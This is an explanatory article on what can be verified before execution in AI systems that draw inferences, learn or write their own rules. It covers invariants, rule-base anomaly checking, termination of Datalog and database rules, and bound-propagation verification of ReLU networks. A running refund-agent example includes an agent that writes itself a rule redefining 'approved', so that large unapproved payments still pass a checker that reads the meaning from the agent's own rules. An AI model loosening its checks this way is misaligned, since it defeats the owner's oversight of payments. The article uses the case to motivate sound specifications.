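# What can be verified before execution in AI systems that generate their own inferences and rules

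## What does it mean to verify a reasoning system before it runs?

Static verification means showing that a system has a property by analysing its text or structure, without running it. It is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs and circuits as mathematical objects and proves theorems about them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives seL4 as an example. seL4 is a complete operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal description of what it should do, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

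A kernel's code stays the same between the proof and the run. It is harder to say what a proof about a reasoning system covers, because the system draws conclusions that nobody wrote beforehand. Some reasoning systems also learn from data, adopt new rules or write code for their own use. A proof covers the system as it was when checked, and whether the proof still holds a month later depends on what has changed since.

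An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. Its programmers give it three written rules: damaged goods qualify for a refund, refunds above 500 dollars need an employee's approval, and only the account holder may request a refund. At first the agent only applies these rules. Later it learns from past cases, and eventually it writes its own rules. The shop's owner wants to know what she can establish about the agent before it handles its first request, and how much of that will still be true after it starts learning and writing rules.

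### Testing, monitoring and proof

She could test the refund agent by making up a few thousand requests, running it on them and comparing its decisions with the right ones, but the result would hold only for those requests. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) explains that programs in which several processes run side by side can't be tested exhaustively, because the processes can interleave their steps in too many orders, and an untested order may contain a subtle error. The refund agent has a similar problem even as a single process, since customers can combine goods, amounts and complaints in endless ways.

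She could also monitor the agent with a program that runs alongside it and compares what happens with a stated property. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) distinguishes this from testing: a tester constructs inputs and applies them, while a monitor observes whatever execution occurs. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, describe how a monitor can reach a verdict on an unfinished run. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation would satisfy the property, "false" if every continuation would violate it, and "don't know" otherwise. Suppose the property is that the agent never pays more than 500 dollars without approval. After a million correct refunds the verdict is still "don't know", because the next payment might violate the property. If it does, the verdict turns to "false", but the money has already been paid unless the monitor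 can also block payments.

Static verification covers all possible executions at once. That sounds like too much for a finite argument, and Lamport's paper contains a small example of how it works. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for $b$ of them, and another process takes them out. The claim is that the number of messages $n$ satisfies $0 \le n \le b$ at every moment, however long the two run. Lamport attaches an assertion to each point in the program's flowchart and then checks two conditions:

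1. The assertions hold at the start.
2. Any single step that begins in a state where they hold ends in a state where they hold.

With two processes, the second condition includes showing that no step of one process falsifies an assertion attached to the other. The flowchart has only a handful of steps, so the check is short, yet by induction it covers runs of any length. An assertion that stays true throughout a run is an invariant. For the refund agent, a useful invariant would be "every payment above 500 dollars in the ledger has an approval on file". A prover goes through the instructions that write to the ledger or alter the approvals and shows that none of them can break the invariant, however many customers there are.

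### What a proof needs, and what it takes for granted

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the goal of building AI systems that are provably correct against mathematical requirements. It presents formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, $S$; a model of its environment, $E$, meaning everything outside the system that can affect it; and the property to be checked, $\Phi$. The verifier determines whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$. If not, it typically provides a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails.

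The property has to be written as a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system is supposed to do. The rule "Refunds above 500 dollars need approval" is an instruction inside the agent. The matching specification is a claim about the agent's conduct, for instance that in every execution an employee approves every payment above 500 dollars before it is made. Writing the specification involves decisions, such as whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole refund. The wording here applies it to each payment, so the agent could settle a 900-dollar claim in two payments of 450 without approval. A system can therefore meet its specification exactly and still not do what the specification's writer wanted.

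A "yes" is more useful when it comes with a certificate, meaning finite evidence for the claim, checkable by a simple procedure in finite time. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that must decide from the code alone whether a program written by an AI assistant may run, and requires such evidence for every verdict. In his example, the certificate that a program performs a forbidden operation is a number of steps, and one checks it by running the program for that many steps and seeing whether the operation occurs. Checking always ends, though the search for a certificate may go on forever. A formal proof in Lamport's sense, detailed enough for a computer to check, can serve as a certificate that the program never performs the operation. Nobody has to trust whoever found the certificate, which matters a good deal if the finder is an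 AI system.

A guarantee still depends on a trusted base, the parts of a system whose correctness it assumes and does not prove. Ahrendt and colleagues point out that the results of model checking, which exhaustively explores the behaviours of a model, often apply to the model and not to the actual byte code or processor. The results also depend on assumptions about the environment, which a monitor can keep checking while the system runs. For the refund agent, the trusted base includes the compiler, the processor, the database of approvals, the program that checked the proof, and the login service. The agent can fully satisfy its specification and still pay a thief who has the account holder's password.

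The verdict comes from a checker, a procedure that judges versions of the agent, not customers' requests. A checker is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property (a false approval), and complete if it never rejects a system that has it (a false rejection). Bertrand Meyer observes in Communications of the ACM that soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For any sufficiently interesting property, no checker can be both, a limit that follows from computability theory.

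Whether a checker's wrong answer is a false alarm or a soundness failure depends on what the checker is for. Meyer gives the example of a tool that wrongly reports reachable code as unreachable. This is a false alarm in a style checker, but it is unsound in a compiler that deletes unreachable code, because the compiler will remove something the program needs. He thinks soundness matters more, since a missed violation does more damage than a spurious warning, but he adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that gives too many false alarms. A shop owner would probably also switch off a checker that rejected every update to the agent.

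### Three kinds of property

Lamport's 1977 paper divided the properties worth proving into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Pérez-Acle works with a version of each and adds confidentiality, which has a different logical form. All three are semantic properties, meaning they concern what a program does rather than how its text looks.

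**Safety** means that a forbidden act never happens. Write $B(p,t)$ for "program $p$ performs the forbidden act within $t$ steps". Then $p$ is safe when

$$\forall t\; \neg B(p,t).$$

The limit on unapproved refunds and the rule that only the account holder may request a refund are both safety properties. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats this sort of access control as a condition on each individual execution, requiring every operation to be consistent with the requester's rights. A violation occurs at a definite moment, so a finite record is enough to prove it.

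**Response** means that an answer eventually comes. Write $A(p,n,t)$ for "$p$ has given a valid answer to input $n$ within $t$ steps". The property is

$$\forall n\; \exists t\; A(p,n,t).$$

Every request to the refund agent must eventually get a decision. We can't tell from a finite log that this requirement has been broken, because a customer who has waited a year for a decision may still get one tomorrow. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) gives this as the reason a monitor cannot properly decide properties of the form "something good will eventually happen", while model checking can handle them. With a deadline, such as "every request gets a decision within three days", the requirement becomes a safety property, because we know by the end of the third day whether a request was decided in time.

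**Confidentiality** means that the output does not depend on a secret. In Pérez-Acle's version the secret is a single bit, and $\mathrm{Out}(p,h)$ is the whole sequence of values that $p$ publishes when the secret is $h$. The requirement is

$$\mathrm{Out}(p,0) = \mathrm{Out}(p,1).$$

Suppose the shop keeps a hidden fraud flag on some accounts, which prompts a later investigation but must not affect the agent's replies. Nobody can tell from one reply whether the agent has leaked the flag, because that depends on whether the customer would have received the same reply had the flag been different. Checking this requires a second execution for comparison. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) makes the same point about information flow in general. "Hyperproperties" is Clarkson and Schneider's term for properties of a whole set of executions.

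Verification also requires deciding what counts as output. Pérez-Acle's definition covers the values and their order, but not their timing. An agent that sent identical letters to all customers, but sent them two days later to flagged customers, would pass a check based on it.

An agent that instantly refuses every request has all three properties, because it never overpays, always answers, and reveals nothing by refusing. The specification must therefore also require the agent to grant refunds for damaged goods.

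### Three ways to produce something new

A reasoning system can go beyond what its programmers wrote by drawing inferences from fixed rules, by changing learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts inside a component such as a neural network), or by adding rules or code. What still holds afterwards depends on which of these the system does, and the inputs $S$, $E$ and $\Phi$ help explain why.

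An inference is a conclusion the system reaches by applying the rules it already has. Suppose a customer asks for 620 dollars for a cracked television. The agent concludes that the goods qualify, that the amount exceeds 500 dollars, and that the request must wait for an employee. Nobody wrote down that conclusion in advance, but the program $S$ and the property $\Phi$ have not changed. Let $T$ be the set of all executions the system can produce, and $P$ the set of executions a safety or response property permits. The proof established $T \subseteq P$. Since $T$ already contained every execution the rules allow, including this one, everything proved still holds as long as the world stays within $E$.

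If a component trained on several thousand past cases judges damage from the customer's photographs, instead of an employee ticking a box marked "damaged", all three inputs change. $S$ now contains a large set of numbers that change with each round of training. $E$ has to include any photograph a customer might upload, including doctored ones. $\Phi$ is incomplete because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a damaged television, so in practice a set of labelled examples stands in for the definition.

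When a system's learned parameters change, only the proofs that relied on their old values lapse. If the approval check sits outside the learned component, a prover can assume that the component may return any judgement and still show that no payment above 500 dollars goes out unapproved. The set $T$ of executions possible under that assumption includes every execution that any training could lead to. Training restricts the system to a subset $T' \subseteq T$, so if $T \subseteq P$, where $P$ is the set of executions that satisfy the payment rule, then $T' \subseteq P$.

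This argument fails for confidentiality, as Clarkson and Schneider show with an example. A system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for which it chooses. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system meets the policy that they must not depend on it. If the system is then narrowed so that it always outputs the secret bit, it does nothing it could not have done before, but it leaks the secret every time. The refund agent might do the same with two polite wordings for a refusal. As long as either wording can go to any customer, the choice of wording doesn't reveal whether an account is flagged. If training leads the agent to use one wording for flagged accounts and the other for everyone else, each letter is still one it could have sent before, but customers can now tell from the wording whether their accounts are flagged.

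Adding a rule has the opposite effect. A rule is an instruction that licenses conclusions or actions, so a new one can add executions to $T$ that the old proof doesn't cover. Suppose the agent notices how often employees approve claims from regular customers and writes the rule "a customer whose last three claims succeeded counts as approved". This adds a line to $S$. If later rules let the agent call an outside payment service, $E$ grows as well. The danger to $\Phi$ is harder to see. The specification refers to approval, and if the checker takes the meaning of that word from the agent's own rules, the check will still succeed after the meaning has changed.

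If the specification instead names an employee's recorded approval, the property is false from that day on, because the agent immediately pays a regular customer who asks for 800 dollars. The three original rules are unchanged. The new rule mentions neither payments nor the 500-dollar limit, so someone who reads it alone may well find nothing wrong with it. The fault appears only when the old and new rules are checked together.

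## If the rules are fixed, which properties cover every inference the system will ever draw?

When the rules are fixed, a property covers every future inference if it holds for the starting facts and every rule preserves it. The proof is by induction, like Lamport's for the message buffer, but over rule applications instead of program steps.

A derivation is a finite list of statements, each of which is either a given fact or follows by one of the rules from statements earlier in the list. Let $F_0$ be the set of given facts and $I$ the property. A prover has to show two things:

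1. $I$ holds for $F_0$.
2. Whenever $I$ holds for a set of statements $F$, and some rule derives a new statement $s$ from $F$, $I$ also holds for $F \cup \{s\}$.

Every conclusion comes at the end of a finite derivation, so $I$ holds for every conclusion, including those nobody anticipated when writing the rules. The second condition requires one check per rule.

### An invariant for the refund agent

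Suppose that each claim $c$ leads to at most one payment, for the full amount, and that the agent has these rules:

- R1: $\mathrm{Recorded}(c) \rightarrow \mathrm{Approved}(c)$. A claim counts as approved if an employee's approval is on file.
- R2: $\mathrm{Damaged}(c) \rightarrow \mathrm{Qualifies}(c)$. A claim for damaged goods qualifies.
- R3: $\mathrm{Qualifies}(c) \wedge \mathrm{Holder}(c) \wedge \mathrm{Small}(c) \rightarrow \mathrm{Pay}(c)$. The agent pays a qualifying claim of 500 dollars or less if the account holder made it.
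- R4: $\mathrm{Qualifies}(c) \wedge \mathrm{Holder}(c) \wedge \mathrm{Approved}(c) \rightarrow \mathrm{Pay}(c)$. The agent pays a qualifying claim of any size if the account holder made it and it counts as approved.

The shop's other systems supply the facts about records, damage, account holders and amounts, and the agent derives the rest. The owner wants to know that the agent pays only claims that are small or have a recorded approval. A first attempt at the invariant is that if $\mathrm{Pay}(c)$ is in $F$, then $\mathrm{Small}(c)$ or $\mathrm{Recorded}(c)$ is also in $F$.

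R1 and R2 derive no payments, and R3 has $\mathrm{Small}(c)$ among its premises, so all three pass. R4 fails because one of its premises is $\mathrm{Approved}(c)$, and the proposed invariant doesn't guarantee that an approved claim has a supporting record. The owner's property is true but too weak to support its own proof.

We can prove a stronger property by adding a second clause, that if $\mathrm{Approved}(c)$ is in $F$, then so is $\mathrm{Recorded}(c)$. Only R1 derives approvals, and its premise is $\mathrm{Recorded}(c)$. R4 has $\mathrm{Approved}(c)$ as a premise, so the second clause guarantees that $\mathrm{Recorded}(c)$ is also in $F$ whenever R4 applies. Both clauses hold at the start because $F_0$ contains no payments or approvals, and all four rules preserve them. The proof therefore covers every claim that a customer might make, including the one for the 620-dollar television.

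The second clause also helps check new rules. The rule from the previous section, "a customer whose last three claims succeeded counts as approved", breaks the clause because it derives $\mathrm{Approved}(c)$ without having $\mathrm{Recorded}(c)$ among its premises. A checker can reject it without looking at R1 to R4 again, since the clause already captures what R4 requires of an approval.

The proof assumes that nobody can put an approval directly into $F_0$. If a web form let customers fill in the approval field themselves, the induction would fail at its first step. The invariant also doesn't guarantee that customers get an answer. R1 to R4 don't cover undamaged goods, so a customer who returns a working television gets neither a payment nor a refusal.

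### Searching a rule base for anomalies

Gaps like this one were a familiar problem in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a set of if-then rules called a rule base. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines four anomalies that a program can look for without running the expert system, and compares five tools built between 1982 and 1989 to find them.

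The missing rule for undamaged goods is a deficiency, meaning that some permitted input leads to no final conclusion. The opposite problem is ambivalence, where a permitted input leads to conclusions that the designer has declared incompatible. Suppose the shop adds a rule R5, $\mathrm{FinalSale}(c) \rightarrow \mathrm{Refuse}(c)$, for goods sold without a right of return. A damaged final-sale lamp then leads to both a payment and a refusal.

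A rule is redundant if removing it never changes the final conclusions. It may repeat another rule, be a special case of one, or have premises that can never hold together. Rules are circular if they can feed one another in an endless loop, as with "anyone with a degree is a graduate" and "any graduate has a degree". Preece and colleagues treat all four as symptoms of possible errors, since the designer may have intended them. For example, a redundant rule can serve as a shortcut that saves time, but a designer who changes the original rules has to remember to change the shortcut too.

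The early tools compared rules two at a time. The Rule Checker Program, which a Stanford group wrote in 1982 for the medical expert system ONCOCIN, arranged rules in tables and looked for pairs that conflicted or overlapped. Lockheed's CHECK (1985) added a graph of which rules feed which others, and searched it for loops. Neither would detect the lamp problem. CHECK reports a conflict only if two rules have identical premises and contradictory conclusions, and R3 and R5 share no premises.

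KB-Reducer, developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, follows whole chains of rules. It starts with the rules that depend only on inputs, then takes the rules that depend on those, and so on upwards. For each conclusion it computes a label, which lists the smallest sets of inputs sufficient to reach it. On R1 to R5 the labels would be:

- Pay: {Damaged, Holder, Small} or {Damaged, Holder, Recorded}
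- Refuse: {FinalSale}

KB-Reducer then combines the labels of incompatible conclusions. The set {Damaged, Holder, Small, FinalSale} is a possible claim, so the tool reports a contradiction and the inputs that cause it. Lockheed's later system, EVA, works backwards from the forbidden combination. Its theorem prover tries to prove that combination, assuming whatever inputs it needs. If it succeeds, the assumed inputs describe the problem case.

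Missing rules are the hardest anomaly to find, because the obvious method is to check every combination of inputs. Preece and colleagues report on a rule base with 144 rules and 49 parameters, each with three possible values, which gives $3^{49}$ or about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ combinations. Their tool, COVER, generated only about 11,000. It checks only parameters that existing rules connect, and it starts with small combinations so that when it finds a gap, it can skip every larger combination containing that gap. COVER can therefore miss a gap involving two parameters that no rule connects.

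A rule base without any of these anomalies can still be wrong. If someone types 5,000 where the shop's policy says 500, the rules remain consistent and complete. A checker can catch that error only by comparing the rules with a specification.

*Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems* (Waldinger and Stickel, 1992) describes a method that lets the user choose which property to check. The rules, the workings of the rule language and what is known about the subject are all written as axioms. The user's question becomes a conjecture that a theorem prover tries to prove from them. It can concern termination (the rules eventually stop firing), unreachability (the system never enters a certain state) or consistency. For the refund agent, the approval limit would be an unreachability conjecture that no sequence of rule applications leads to a large payment without a record.

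Proving conjectures with a theorem prover is far more flexible than checking for a list of four anomalies, but the prover may search for a long time without finding a proof, and then we don't know whether the conjecture is false or just hard to prove. Waldinger and Stickel use these attempts to develop the specification gradually through a series of conjectures. The refund invariant developed in much the same way, when the failed check of R4 showed that a clause was missing.

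### When do the rules stop?

A system with circular rules can still stop. For example, it might conclude from "Ann has a degree" that Ann is a graduate, and from that conclude that Ann has a degree, which is a statement it started with. If the system continues only when it derives a new statement, it stops there.

Inference always ends in plain Datalog, a rule language for databases. Its rules combine statements about known objects and never introduce new objects, so the number of possible statements is limited from the start. With $n$ objects, a relation with $k$ columns can hold at most $n^k$ rows. For example, a table that records who manages whom among 1,000 people has at most a million rows. Every useful step adds a row, so the process eventually runs out of rows to add. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2005) note in *Data exchange* that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial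 in the size of the starting data, and that the rules give the same result in whatever order they are applied.

The counting argument fails once a rule can require an object that isn't in the database yet. Take these two rules, where $\mathrm{Mgr}(x,y)$ means that $y$ manages $x$:

$$\mathrm{Emp}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\; \mathrm{Mgr}(x,y) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Mgr}(x,y) \rightarrow \mathrm{Emp}(y)$$

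The first rule states that every employee has a manager, and the second that every manager is an employee. Initially, the only recorded employee is Ann. On its own, the first rule creates a placeholder $m_1$ for Ann's unknown manager and stops, because $m_1$ isn't listed as an employee. On its own, the second rule adds each recorded manager to the list of employees and stops. When the rules run together, the second makes $m_1$ an employee, so the first creates $m_2$ to manage $m_1$, and so on without end.

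Real companies satisfy both rules with a finite staff, for instance because the owner is her own manager. The procedure can't assume this about Ann, since nothing in the rules or the data implies it. Fagin and colleagues prove, by induction over the steps, that whenever the procedure finishes, its result fits into every database that satisfies the rules and contains the starting data. Making Ann her own manager would lose that guarantee, because her manager may well be someone else.

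They also give a test, weak acyclicity, that a checker can apply to the rules before seeing any data. It draws a graph with a node for every column of every table. For each rule, and each variable that appears on both sides of it, the checker draws two kinds of arrow from the columns where the variable occurs on the left:

- an ordinary arrow to each column on the right where the same variable occurs, because the rule can copy a value there;
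- a special arrow to each column on the right that receives a new object.

The rules are weakly acyclic if no cycle contains a special arrow. In the example, the first rule gives a special arrow from the employee column to the manager column, because it can create a manager for every employee. The second rule gives an ordinary arrow back, which completes a cycle containing the special arrow. The two rules therefore fail the test together, although each passes on its own.

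Ranking the columns shows why passing guarantees termination. A column's rank is the largest number of special arrows on any path leading into it. Columns of rank 0 never receive new objects. Columns of rank 1 can only receive new objects created from values in columns of rank 0, and the number of those values is limited. The same reasoning applies to each higher rank in turn, with a polynomial bound at every rank, and there can't be more ranks than columns. The total number of values is therefore bounded by a polynomial in the size of the data, and so are the numbers of rows and steps.

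Fagin and colleagues show how a small change to a set of rules can guarantee that inference stops. In their example, every manager of a department must work in some department, and every department with an employee must have a manager. Each new manager may need a new department, which needs another new manager. If the first rule instead says that managers work in the department they manage, it no longer creates departments, and inference stops.

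The refund agent could have the same problem, with real money. A claim creates a new object, the payment, which is harmless as long as payments don't lead to further claims. But suppose a later rule opens a five-dollar goodwill claim for every payment, and another rule pays goodwill claims automatically. The agent would keep paying five dollars forever and never violate the approval limit, because every payment is below 500 dollars.

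### Rules that overwrite data

So far the rules have only added statements. Many databases also run production rules, which insert, delete or change data when a condition becomes true. These rules can loop without creating new objects, because one rule can keep undoing another's changes. According to *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, no procedure can decide for every set of such rules whether it terminates, a limit closely related to the halting problem. Static tests therefore look for conditions that are sufficient to guarantee termination.

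Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein published such tests in 1992 for Starburst, an experimental database system at IBM. Their termination test uses a graph of the rules, with an arrow from one rule to another if the first may trigger the second. If the graph has no cycle, the rules always terminate. The test's usefulness depends on how accurate the arrows are, and the 1992 method compared rules only superficially, by checking whether one changes data that the other depends on.

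*An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (Baralis and Widom, 1994) illustrates the difference with two rules for bank accounts. One sets the interest rate to 0% if the balance is below $500 and the rate is above 0%. The other raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and change the interest rate, so the 1992 method flags a possible loop and can't establish that the pair terminates. The improved method symbolically computes how one rule's action can affect the other's condition. A rate of 0% isn't between 1% and 2%, so there is no arrow from the first rule to the second, and the pair always terminates.

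A cycle that remains after this closer analysis may still be harmless. For example, a rule that takes ten dollars off the price of an unsold lamp while the price is above 100 dollars triggers itself but soon stops. Debray and Hickey, in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules*, point out that rules that repeat until a condition is met arise naturally, and that tests based on acyclic graphs can't approve them. In the terms of the previous section, these tests are sound but incomplete.

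Even if the rules terminate, the result may depend on the order they fire in. Suppose one rule halves the refund on used goods, another deducts $10 for postage, and each applies once. A $100 refund becomes $40 if the halving comes first and $45 if the deduction comes first. A rule set is confluent if the final state never depends on the order.

Tests can easily miss such a dependence. NASA's Remote Agent, a program that controlled the Deep Space One probe, froze in flight after a year of extensive testing (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004, *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*). Two parts of the program running at the same time had blocked each other under timing conditions that had never occurred in the tests.

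Static analysis can prove confluence by comparing rules in pairs. Two rules commute if running them in either order always gives the same state. Baralis and Widom check this by showing that neither rule can switch the other on or off or change the effect of the other's action. If all pairs commute, any two complete runs from the same starting point execute the same rules, possibly in a different order, and end in the same state.

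This test is also stricter than it needs to be. For an account with 300 dollars and a rate of 1.5%, the two bank rules leave the rate at 0% in either order, but the pair still fails the commutativity check because setting the rate to zero disables the rule that would have raised it. Baralis and Widom see no way to relax the requirement for rule systems in which no rule has priority over another.

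### What a new rule costs

Much of this work remains valid when the system gains a rule, provided that rules only add statements and none of them depends on the absence of a statement. Every old derivation still works, so the system can still reach its old conclusions. Any request that used to get a decision still gets one as long as the rules still terminate, and adding a rule in plain Datalog can't prevent termination. These guarantees may not hold with a rule such as "pay unless there is a fraud report", because a new rule that derives fraud reports can block payments that customers used to receive.

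When a rule is added, only that rule has to be checked against the invariant, because the old rules have already passed. The new rule could even come with a proof that it preserves the invariant. More checking is needed if the shop's owner wants a rule that the invariant forbids. For example, if she decides that approvals by telephone should count, she has to change the invariant's second clause, and then every existing rule has to be checked against the new version.

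Termination and confluence depend on how rules interact, so examining the new rule alone isn't enough, as the employee and manager rules showed. But the earlier comparisons still hold. For termination, a checker adds the new rule's arrows to the graph and looks for cycles that pass through them. For confluence, it compares the new rule with each old one. With 100 old rules, that takes 100 comparisons, while rechecking every pair would take 5,050.

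Checking for contradictions takes much more computation, since any chain of rules that includes the new rule might produce a contradiction. Preece and colleagues sort the checks by how the computation they require grows with the rule base. It grows linearly for simple checks of how rules connect, quadratically for comparisons of all pairs, and exponentially in the worst case for checks that follow complete chains. KB-Reducer needed ten hours of computing time on a 1980s workstation to check 570 rules. After a change, it should only have to recompute the affected labels. For example, a new way to qualify for a refund would change the labels for Qualifies and Pay but not the one for Refuse.

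Preece and colleagues suggest running the fast checks whenever someone adds a few rules, and the exponential ones only after major modifications. That's reasonable when people write the rules and think about each one. But R5 was a single short rule, and only an exponential check would have found the contradiction it caused. An agent that writes its own rules every day would need that check every day, unless the owner can express what she cares about as an invariant and test each new rule against it.

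## What can be proved about a trained neural network before it is used?

A neural network is one long formula whose numbers are all set together in training. A prover therefore has no separate rules to check one at a time, but it can still work with the formula itself. The usual theorem about a network has the form "for every input in this region, the output lies in that set", where the region typically allows a range of values for each number in the input.

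The formula is built in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. Much of the work on verification deals with one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, and finding its largest value over a region would be easy. Each ReLU follows one of two linear formulas, depending on the sign of its input, so a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of formulas to consider.

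### Bounding a tiny network over a region

Suppose the shop trains a network to suggest what share of the price to refund for a cracked television. The input $x$ is the cracked fraction of the screen, from 0 to 1, and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The owner wants a proof that the network never suggests more than 60% of the price, which means $y \le 0.6$ for every $x$ in $[0,1]$.

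A verifier encodes the opposite claim as constraints: $0 \le x \le 1$, the equation for $y$, and $y > 0.6$. Any $x$ that satisfies them all is a counterexample. If there is none, the theorem is true.

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of any way to rule out a counterexample. It passes a lower and an upper bound through the network unit by unit. Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies in $[0,1]$. The second unit's input lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so its output lies in $[0, 0.5]$. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives $y \in [-0.5, 1]$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the theorem. For $y$ to reach 1, $x$ would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second. The method allows this because it bounds each unit separately, without using the fact that both receive the same $x$.

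Splitting the region at $x = 0.5$, where the second ReLU switches on, removes the problem, provided that the verifier keeps $x$ as a symbol:

- If $x \le 0.5$, the second unit outputs 0, so $y = x$, which lies in $[0, 0.5]$.
- If $x \ge 0.5$, both units are on, so $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$.

Together the two cases give $y \in [0, 0.5]$, which proves the theorem. Both the split and the symbol are necessary. With plain intervals, the right half still gives an upper bound of 1.

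Linear bound propagation can sometimes avoid the split. It bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines and carries those bounds through the network. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z$ for every $z$, we have $y \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$ over the whole region at once. The bound $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0$ is also valid, but it gives only $y \le x$, an upper bound of 1. The lower line can pass through the origin with any slope between 0 and 1, and a verifier has to find a slope that gives a tight enough bound.

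In larger networks, even the best linear bounds are often too loose for a proof. Verifiers then combine them with case splitting, a method called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds, pick a ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative, treat the two cases separately, and repeat until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the strongest tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds automatically to tighten them.

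A checker that uses only bounds is sound but incomplete, because it may fail to prove a property that holds. Splitting every ReLU also makes it complete, at least in exact arithmetic. The rule that no checker can be both sound and complete applies to programs that may run forever, but a network of this kind always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Checking can still take too long, because $n$ ReLUs can produce $2^n$ cases.

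### Collision avoidance and the cost of splitting

Until 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

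Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. This kind of evidence is far from enough in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the accepted rate of catastrophic failure at about one per billion flight hours, and calculate that it would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone that a system meets it.

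Reluplex avoids most of the $2^{300}$ cases by postponing the splits. It represents each ReLU as two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to mismatch while it searches for a counterexample. It then repairs the mismatches one by one and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs determined the sign of every other ReLU's input.

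Reluplex checked ten properties. One is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and this held for all 42 networks tested. Another limits the score that "clear of conflict" can receive when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this second property for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on four more.

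A third property failed on 35 of 36 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising one turn they may advise another. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, which means the fault was in the specification.

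They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among a large group of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that a single layer and a simple specification are enough to make the problem this hard. We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0), and a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". That condition becomes the unit

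$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c)),$$

which outputs 0 if the condition is met and 1 if it isn't. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all these units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition is met. To exclude in-between inputs such as 0.5, a second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all variables $x$. Each term is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The first output can reach 1 while the second is 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

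Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation. Running the network is enough to check a violating input, but the check is quick only if the input doesn't need an enormous number of digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that it doesn't, a step that an earlier argument left unproved. No comparably short certificate is known for the claim that no violation exists.

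### How far verifiers have come

The worst case is a poor guide to the networks people want to verify. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs the available tools on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time.

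Its results on seven of the sets show how uneven the difficulty is:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
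| Hard cases from robustly trained classifiers | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

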